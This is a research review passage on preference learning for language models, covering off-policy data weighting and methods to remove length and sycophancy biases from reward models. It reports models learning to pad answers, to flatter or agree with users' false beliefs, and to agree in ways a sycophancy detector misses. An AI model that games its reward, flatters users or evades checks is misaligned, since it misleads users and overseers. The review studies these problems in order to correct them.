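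$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(y,y_1)+\hat g(y,y_2)\big] \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\rho(y_1)-\rho(y_2)\big)\big(Z-\hat g(y_1,y_2)\big)$$

The first part is the prediction, and the second corrects it with the recorded choice. Suppose the preference model always predicts 0.5. If the new model is twice as likely as the reference policy to write $y_1$ and half as likely to write $y_2$, and the person preferred $y_1$, the correction adds $0.5 \times 1.5 \times 0.5 = 0.375$. If the reference policy is correct, averaging such estimates over many pairs gives the true preference rate, even though the predictions are useless. If the preference model is correct instead, the correction averages zero, so errors in the reference policy don't bias the estimate.

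The method also requires an upper limit on the ratios $\rho$, and Xu and colleagues clip large ones. It doesn't rely on the Bradley-Terry model, so it can handle circular preferences. But a preference model counts as correct here if it predicts the annotators' choices. If the annotators favour length or flattery, both parts of the estimate converge on how often people with those biases would prefer the new model.

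To check the theory, the researchers trained a small model to write positive film reviews and used a sentiment classifier to supply the preferences. The true preference rate was 0.681. They corrupted the preference model by replacing its predictions with random numbers, and the reference policy by using the model without fine-tuning. When they corrupted both, the error hardly improved beyond 800 comparisons. When they left at least one of them uncorrupted, the error became much smaller as the data grew.

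They also trained models on human comparisons of summaries and of chat answers, and used GPT-4o-mini to judge the results. On summaries, their method clearly beat both DPO and PPO. DPO may have done poorly because the available reference policy came from a different dataset and was probably wrong. In chat, the version with a Bradley-Terry preference model beat PPO 57 per cent of the time and roughly tied with DPO, while a version with a more general preference model did best. They acknowledge that variance remains a problem when the two policies differ greatly, and that they did not test much larger models.

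### Fresh labels or old ones?

The alternative to weighting is to collect new labels on the current model's own answers. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?*, tested when this pays. They trained three models with DPO for up to two rounds, using either the UltraFeedback answers or answers that the model had just written. The same AI judge, PairRM, labelled both kinds, so the comparison isolates where the answers came from. The scores are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

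| Training data | Llama 3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Other models' answers, one round | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own answers, one round | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Other models' answers, two rounds | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Other models' answers, then own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |

In the first round, Llama 3 gained three times as much from its own answers as from other models' answers, and a second round on its own answers took it to 44.5 per cent. Zephyr gained more from other models' answers at first and more from its own afterwards. Phi-2 got worse when it started with its own. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model first needs varied examples to learn what the judge prefers, and benefits from its own answers once they are good enough. Zhou and colleagues also found that models differed. Mistral did slightly better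 on other models' answers and Llama 3 on its own, but both models did best when the training data combined their own answers with GPT-4-turbo's.

More recent evidence favours a model's own answers. The main experiments in *CroCo* (2026) trained language models on preferences between their own answers, and EuroLLM-9B did better in 10 of 14 settings. When the researchers used answers from another model, aya-3B, instead, the gain was at most 1.7 points, and many scores stayed flat or fell slightly. They attribute the difference to which model wrote the answers, not to the quality of the answers.

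A model's own answers have a limitation too. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, points out that preference training on them can help the model choose between things it already writes, but cannot introduce good behaviour that it rarely shows. This may be why Phi-2 gained nothing from its own answers at the start. Another model's answers can supply that behaviour.

The experiments by Sun and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues used AI judges for the new labels, so they show the value of fresh answers when labelling is cheap. With human annotators, the same improvement might not justify the cost. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that methods that update the data throughout training need frequent access to a judge. As a compromise, it generates one batch of the model's own answers in advance, which engineers can mix with older data.

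An engineer with access to the old model can calculate how much new labels would add. In the example with 10,000 old comparisons, weighting left the equivalent of about 400 new ones, so 1,000 new comparisons would be more informative. If the model had barely changed, the old comparisons could still be equivalent to nearly 10,000 new ones. This calculation measures only variance, so it can be misleading if the old data contain no answers like the current model's.

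New labels from the same annotators have the same biases as the old ones, but they show how annotators respond to what the model writes now. Once a feature appears in nearly every answer, as in the experiment by Hahm and colleagues, new comparisons do little to reinforce it, but annotators also have few answers without it to choose from.

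## Can length, flattery and other content biases be removed from a reward model?

Annotators often choose the longer of two answers. They may like length itself, or the longer answer may tell them more. Suppose that in some dataset, every extra 100 words add one useful fact and raise an answer's score by 0.4. The increase could come entirely from the fact or entirely from the length, and both explanations predict the same choices for every pair in the dataset. But if an answer is padded with 100 empty words, the first explanation predicts no increase in its score, while the second predicts an increase of 0.4. If the reward model learns the second, a language model trained with it will learn to pad its answers.

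### What has to vary

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat this as a causal question, asking how people's choices would change if only one feature of an answer were changed. We can answer this from recorded comparisons if each label shows what the annotator would choose when given that pair, if nothing unrecorded influences both the pairs she sees and her preferences, and if every possible pair has some chance of appearing.

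No dataset can include every possible text. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a limited set of features, such as accuracy, tone and length, determines the reward, and they require only that every combination of features can appear. Even this requirement is demanding, because complete answers usually need some elaboration. Answers that are both complete and short are therefore rare, and separating the effect of completeness from that of length takes a lot of data. If such answers never appeared, no amount of data would be enough.

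To measure how much missing combinations reduce accuracy, they used answers from UltraFeedback with ratings for truthfulness and for following instructions. They generated the preference labels from a known rule that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight, and varied the correlation between the two ratings in the training data. Then they tested the reward models on new pairs where the two ratings tended to move in opposite directions. Accuracy was 64.5 per cent when the ratings had been uncorrelated in training, 59.7 per cent at a correlation of 0.6 and 57.8 per cent at 0.9. On new pairs that resembled the training data, accuracy fell only from 69.3 to 67.6 per cent, so most of the loss would not have shown up in an ordinary held-out test. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63.

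Assigning prompts to annotators at random does not help, because length and completeness remain correlated. Engineers would have to vary length itself, for instance by writing a long and a short version of the same content and choosing at random which one to show. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend this kind of deliberate data collection over relying on changes to the model's design.

Whether length counts as a bias also depends on what else the engineer measures. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call a feature spurious if true quality doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the other listed features are known. If the list includes the number of useful facts, length may well be spurious. If it doesn't, length is a clue to that number, and removing its influence also removes some information about quality. When the data are not enough to decide, Frauen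 and colleagues suggest methods such as sensitivity analysis, which calculates how much the conclusion would change under different assumptions about the bias.

### Subtracting the effect of length

The simplest correction estimates how much the reward rises with length and takes that amount off:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g\,\ell(x,y)$$

Here $\ell$ is the answer's length and $g$ is its coefficient in a regression of the reward on length and any other features the engineer has listed.

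Length-controlled AlpacaEval, introduced in 2024, applies the same idea to evaluation. It fits a regression to an AI judge's choices, with a term for the difference in length, then calculates how often a model would have won if that difference had been zero. Suppose a model wins 60 per cent of its comparisons, which is a log-odds of 0.41, and the regression attributes 0.3 of that 0.41 to length. Subtracting the 0.3 leaves 0.11, which is a win rate of about 53 per cent. If the model's answers were longer because they contained more useful information, the adjustment also removes some of the advantage it deserved.

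A regression of reward on length can also pick up differences between prompts that have nothing to do with length bias. For example, answers to factual questions might average 50 words and a score of 1, while essays average 450 words and a score of 3, even though length makes no difference among answers to the same prompt. A regression on all the answers together would still show the reward rising by about half a point per 100 words. Subtracting this trend would penalise the longer of two equally good essays, although the original reward model had no length bias. Training and best-of-N selection compare answers to the same prompt, so only the relationship within each prompt matters.

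Lamparth and colleagues found this problem in a published correction from 2025, which fits a smooth curve to reward and length. They applied it to five reward models and used each to pick the best of several answers. On AlpacaEval prompts, the average size of the overall correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, all four newer reward models now favoured shorter answers, and for three the correlation was stronger than before the correction. Length-controlled win rates rose for two reward models and fell for two others. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one reward model's choices became 3.6 percentage points less accurate.

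ODIN (2024) aims to remove length bias while the reward model is being trained. The reward model has two outputs, or heads, which together predict the annotators' choices. One head learns to follow length, and the other learns to score quality without being correlated with length. Engineers then discard the length head and train the language model on the quality head alone. But if longer answers contain more facts, part of the score for those facts can end up in the length head and be lost when it is discarded. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also object in *Beyond Reward Hacking* that ODIN was built for a single bias.

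### Pairs that differ in one feature

Engineers can supply the missing combinations by editing answers. They take an answer, change only its length or tone, and add the two versions to the training data as a tie. If $d$ is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-d)$$

This is smallest at $d=0$, so training pushes the reward model to score both versions equally. In the opening example, equal scores for an answer and its padded version would show that the 0.4 comes from the facts.

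It is difficult to change one feature of a response without changing others. Wang and colleagues remark that it is very hard to turn a 100-word response into the 50-word response that would otherwise have been written. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had a language model solve each GSM8K problem many times and kept one correct and one incorrect solution, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. They then told the same model to expand the correct solution by adding explanation, detailing every step and including more context. The expanded solutions averaged 477 words and differed from the originals in content as well as length. The added content matters little in a test of whether the reward model picks the correct solution, but for an open question, an annotator could reasonably prefer the fuller version.

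Some kinds of flattery are easier to edit than others. An engineer can add a compliment to an answer without changing its facts. But changing a correction to agree with the user's false belief makes the answer wrong, so two answers that differ in whether they endorse that belief can't be equally accurate.

### Making the reward independent of a feature

Because edited pairs are hard to make, Wang and colleagues use a condition that they can check on ordinary data. A reward model that ignores length should give long and short answers the same spread of scores. They sort answers into $M$ groups by length and add a penalty to the usual loss:

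$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \lambda \sum_{m,\,m'} \mathrm{MMD}\big(P_m, P_{m'}\big)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss and $P_m$ is the distribution of rewards in group $m$. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are identical.

A model can pass this test and still respond to length, because it could reward padding on some prompts and punish it on others, leaving the overall distributions equal. The test can also be too strict. If long answers really are better on average, requiring equal distributions hides the difference. Wang and colleagues therefore tried a second version, which compares chosen answers only with chosen ones and rejected answers only with rejected ones. Long answers can then score higher overall if annotators chose them more often.

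The sycophancy test used questions in which the user tentatively suggests an answer. In the training data, the phrase "Yes, you are right." opened the preferred response 80 per cent of the time and the rejected one otherwise. After reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model, the language model used the phrase in all 50 sampled responses for 93 per cent of test prompts. That share fell to 63 per cent with the first version of the penalty and 20 per cent with the second. The user's suggested answer was always correct, though, so the test measured the use of a stock phrase rather than a willingness to endorse false beliefs.

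The researchers also trained models to classify reviews as positive or negative. They had selected the training reviews so that all the positive ones mentioned a particular topic, such as food, and the models could use the topic as a shortcut. The table averages the results for three topics per dataset. Accuracy is for reviews that mention the topic, and the bias score is the size of the shift that the topic causes in the predictions, so 0 is best:

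| | Ordinary reward model | Penalty on all answers | Penalty within chosen and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, accuracy | 70% | 98% | 99% |
| Yelp, bias | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| IMDB, accuracy | 74% | 88% | 58% |
| IMDB, bias | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| Amazon shoes, accuracy | 67% | 65% | 82% |
| Amazon shoes, bias | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

On IMDB film reviews, the version that removed most of the bias also lowered accuracy by 16 points. Wang and colleagues leave explaining the drop to later work.

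In a test of length bias, both versions gave a better trade-off between length and win rate than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. Another experiment tested whether they could make the reward independent of the race, gender and age of people mentioned in the text. The average discrimination score fell from 0.121 to 0.058 with the first version and to 0.084 with the second. However, the second version raised the score for implicit gender bias from 0.181 to 0.264.

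Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tried a related method on comparisons in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Each group had mostly seen its own kind of prompt. They trained an extra network to predict an annotator's goal from the reward model's internal representation, and trained the representation to make that prediction fail. This improved accuracy on combinations of goal and prompt that had only a few examples in the training data. When the data contained no examples, every design they tried scored just below 55 per cent on those combinations.

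### Editing a finished reward model

The method of Fein and colleagues, which they call mechanistic reward shaping, needs no retraining. Before a reward model produces its score, it represents the answer as a list of numbers, $h$. The researchers average $h$ over answers with a feature and over answers without it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $p$, and they remove the part of $h$ that lies along it:

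$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^{\top}h)\,p$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the whole component. If the final layer is linear with weights $w$, the score falls by $\alpha\,(p^{\top}h)(w^{\top}p)$. The method therefore resembles regressing out length, but it uses the model's internal measure of verbosity instead of a word count.

They tested it on five public reward models, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. The table shows how often each model scored the correct solution to a GSM8K problem above the incorrect one, before and after the edit:

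| Reward model | Short correct solution | Expanded correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (an older model) | 50% → 46% | 84% → 47% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79% → 79% | 68% → 76% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 85% → 85% | 71% → 81% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81% → 82% | 56% → 76% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75% → 75% | 68% → 70% |

DeBERTa beat chance only when the correct solution was also the longer one, so its 84 per cent came from length. The four newer models had the opposite bias and often preferred a short wrong solution to a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length and had overcorrected. The edit narrowed the gap whether a model favoured long or short solutions, although the change for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant.

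The edit also reduced the penalty for expressing doubt. Before the edit, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 23 percentage points. Afterwards, the loss was below 2 points for every model. A correct, direct answer also lost some of its advantage over the same answer with a hedge. On GSM8K problems that it judged correctly, Skywork-Llama-8B went from preferring the direct version every time to preferring it 60 per cent of the time. A similar edit reduced the effect of answer order in multiple-choice questions, but only for some models.

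Agreement with the user was much harder to remove. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model judged correctly by itself and had the user suggest a wrong answer. The models then preferred the wrong answer in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. On one set of questions, the edit lowered this rate from 37 to 16 per cent for Skywork-Qwen-8B. But when the model had been wrong and the user suggested the right answer, the edit also lowered its acceptance of that answer, from 57 to 17 per cent. For AllenAI-Llama-8B on GSM8K, the edit raised acceptance of wrong suggestions from 76 to 89 per cent and lowered acceptance of right ones from 96 to 28 per cent. Removing a single direction apparently cannot remove deference while preserving sensible use of what the user knows.

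A bias toward certain language models' writing styles also remains. Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable each of 4,800 answers was under one language model than under a group of others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. They did not try to remove this bias because they think its sources vary between prompts and are mixed up with the content.

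After the length edit, average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, fell from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. The researchers counted a loss as acceptable if it was reliably below 5 points, which is a lenient standard. The right strength for an edit also varied by model. At full strength, removing the directions linked to stated confidence raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B.

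The length edit was tested in use by having each reward model choose the best of 64 answers. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval improved for four of the five models, and average accuracy on GSM8K rose from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. The AlpacaEval test required a new probe built from AlpacaEval answers, so an engineer may need a separate probe for each kind of task.

### A penalty on agreement

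Shapira and colleagues approach sycophancy from the other end. They leave the reward model alone and subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. As before, $t$ is the strength of optimisation, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{tr}$ over the starting model's agreeing and correcting answers. Their penalty for prompt $x$ is

$$\lambda(x) = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{t}\log\frac{m_1(x)}{m_0(x)}\right\}$$

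Subtracting $\lambda$ from the reward of every agreeing answer divides $m_1$ by $e^{t\lambda}$. This choice of $\lambda$ makes $m_1/m_0$ equal to 1, so training leaves the odds of agreement unchanged. If training without the penalty would reduce agreement, the penalty is zero.

The penalty usually depends on the strength. In the earlier example where most agreeing answers were pleasant and a few were appalling, it is 0.30 at strength 1 and 0.38 at strength 5. But when annotators prefer agreement in 55 per cent of otherwise even comparisons, it is 0.2 at every strength.

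Shapira and colleagues call the correction minimal because, of all the policies that agree with the user no more often than the starting model, it gives the one closest in KL divergence to the result of ordinary RLHF. It keeps the relative probabilities that ordinary training would give to any two answers that agree with the user, or to any two that correct the user. But the penalty removes only the sycophancy that training would add, so if the starting model endorses a false belief 30 per cent of the time, the corrected model will too.

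Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take too much computation, so the paper also derives a single penalty that prevents agreement from increasing on average. With this penalty, agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

In either form, the method requires a detector that recognises when a prompt conveys a false belief and when an answer endorses it. Suppose that the starting model agrees 30 per cent of the time and that the detector misses a tenth of the agreeing answers, perhaps because they endorse the belief only by implication. With the 55 per cent preference and a strength of 10, the missed answers grow from 3 to about 19 per cent of all answers, and overall agreement reaches 41 per cent. This is below the 76 per cent reached without a penalty, but the model has learned to agree in ways that the detector misses, a risk that Shapira and colleagues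 warn about.

They did not train a model with the penalty. They cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman subtracted a similar agreement signal from the reward and found less sycophancy under best-of-N selection. This experiment doesn't show whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of RLHF than a cruder one would.

### When one bias replaces another

Lamparth and colleagues tested what happens to other features when engineers penalise length. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a public reward model and GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, subtracting $\lambda$ points for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times. As $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 8, the results changed as follows:

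| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so testing on MMLU alone would not have revealed the problem. Confidence and accuracy did not change when the model was trained without the penalty, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues think it discouraged hedging, because hedges add length and reward models score confident answers higher. The experiment does not show how much of the lost accuracy came from overconfidence and how much from having less room to answer.

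A simple case shows why such shifts occur. Suppose that features of the starting model's answers follow a normal distribution and that the reward is a weighted sum of them. Removing a length term with coefficient $g$ then changes the average of any other feature $\phi$ by

$$-\,t\,g\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(\ell,\phi)$$

where the covariance is over the starting model's answers. If longer answers hedge more, removing the reward for length reduces hedging. The same formula applies to true quality, so the correction helps if longer answers tend to be worse and does harm if they tend to be better.

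With $t$, $g$ and the standard deviations all equal to 1, the same correction has very different effects on four starting models:

| Correlation of length with another surface feature | Correlation of length with quality | Change in the other feature | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

Lamparth and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that scores on a fixed set of test answers cannot distinguish these outcomes. Every row has the same reward model, correction and test answers, and therefore the same test scores. Even knowing the true quality of every test answer would not help, because the outcome depends on what the language model writes after training.

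Length may also be linked to sycophancy. The researchers examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophantic responses, although it had no significant effect on sycophancy in the GRPO experiment.

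### Who judges the corrected model?

Successfully removing a bias from a reward model lowers its measured accuracy, because the held-out preference labels have the same bias as the training labels. If annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers 60 per cent of the time, a reward model that always favours the longer answer agrees with 60 per cent of their labels, while one that ignores length agrees with half.

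An AI judge may also favour long or confident answers. Wang and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 to check that their discrimination penalty had not made the model less useful, so GPT-4's preferences affect that result. Length-controlled win rates correct only for length. The damage from the length penalty was visible on TriviaQA because its questions have known answers, but much of what people ask a chatbot can't be checked this way.

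Accuracy also depends only on how a reward model orders answers, not on the size of the gaps between their rewards. When Fein and colleagues removed the direction linked to doubt from one of the Skywork models, its accuracy on RewardBench 2 changed by only 0.1 points, but the average gap between the rewards of good and bad answers shrank from 20.2 to 5.2. In RLHF, this would have the same effect as making the KL penalty roughly four times as strong.

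Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward to train at least two different language models or select their answers. They also recommend comparing these answers with those from the uncorrected reward on correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy. Of the 30 published works they surveyed on correcting preference learning, none measured how confident the resulting answers were, and none reported enough to show that a correction had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere. Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting, including the method of Fein and colleagues, which did worse than no correction on one of five reward models. Another twelve reported better answers after training or selection but did not track the other biases.
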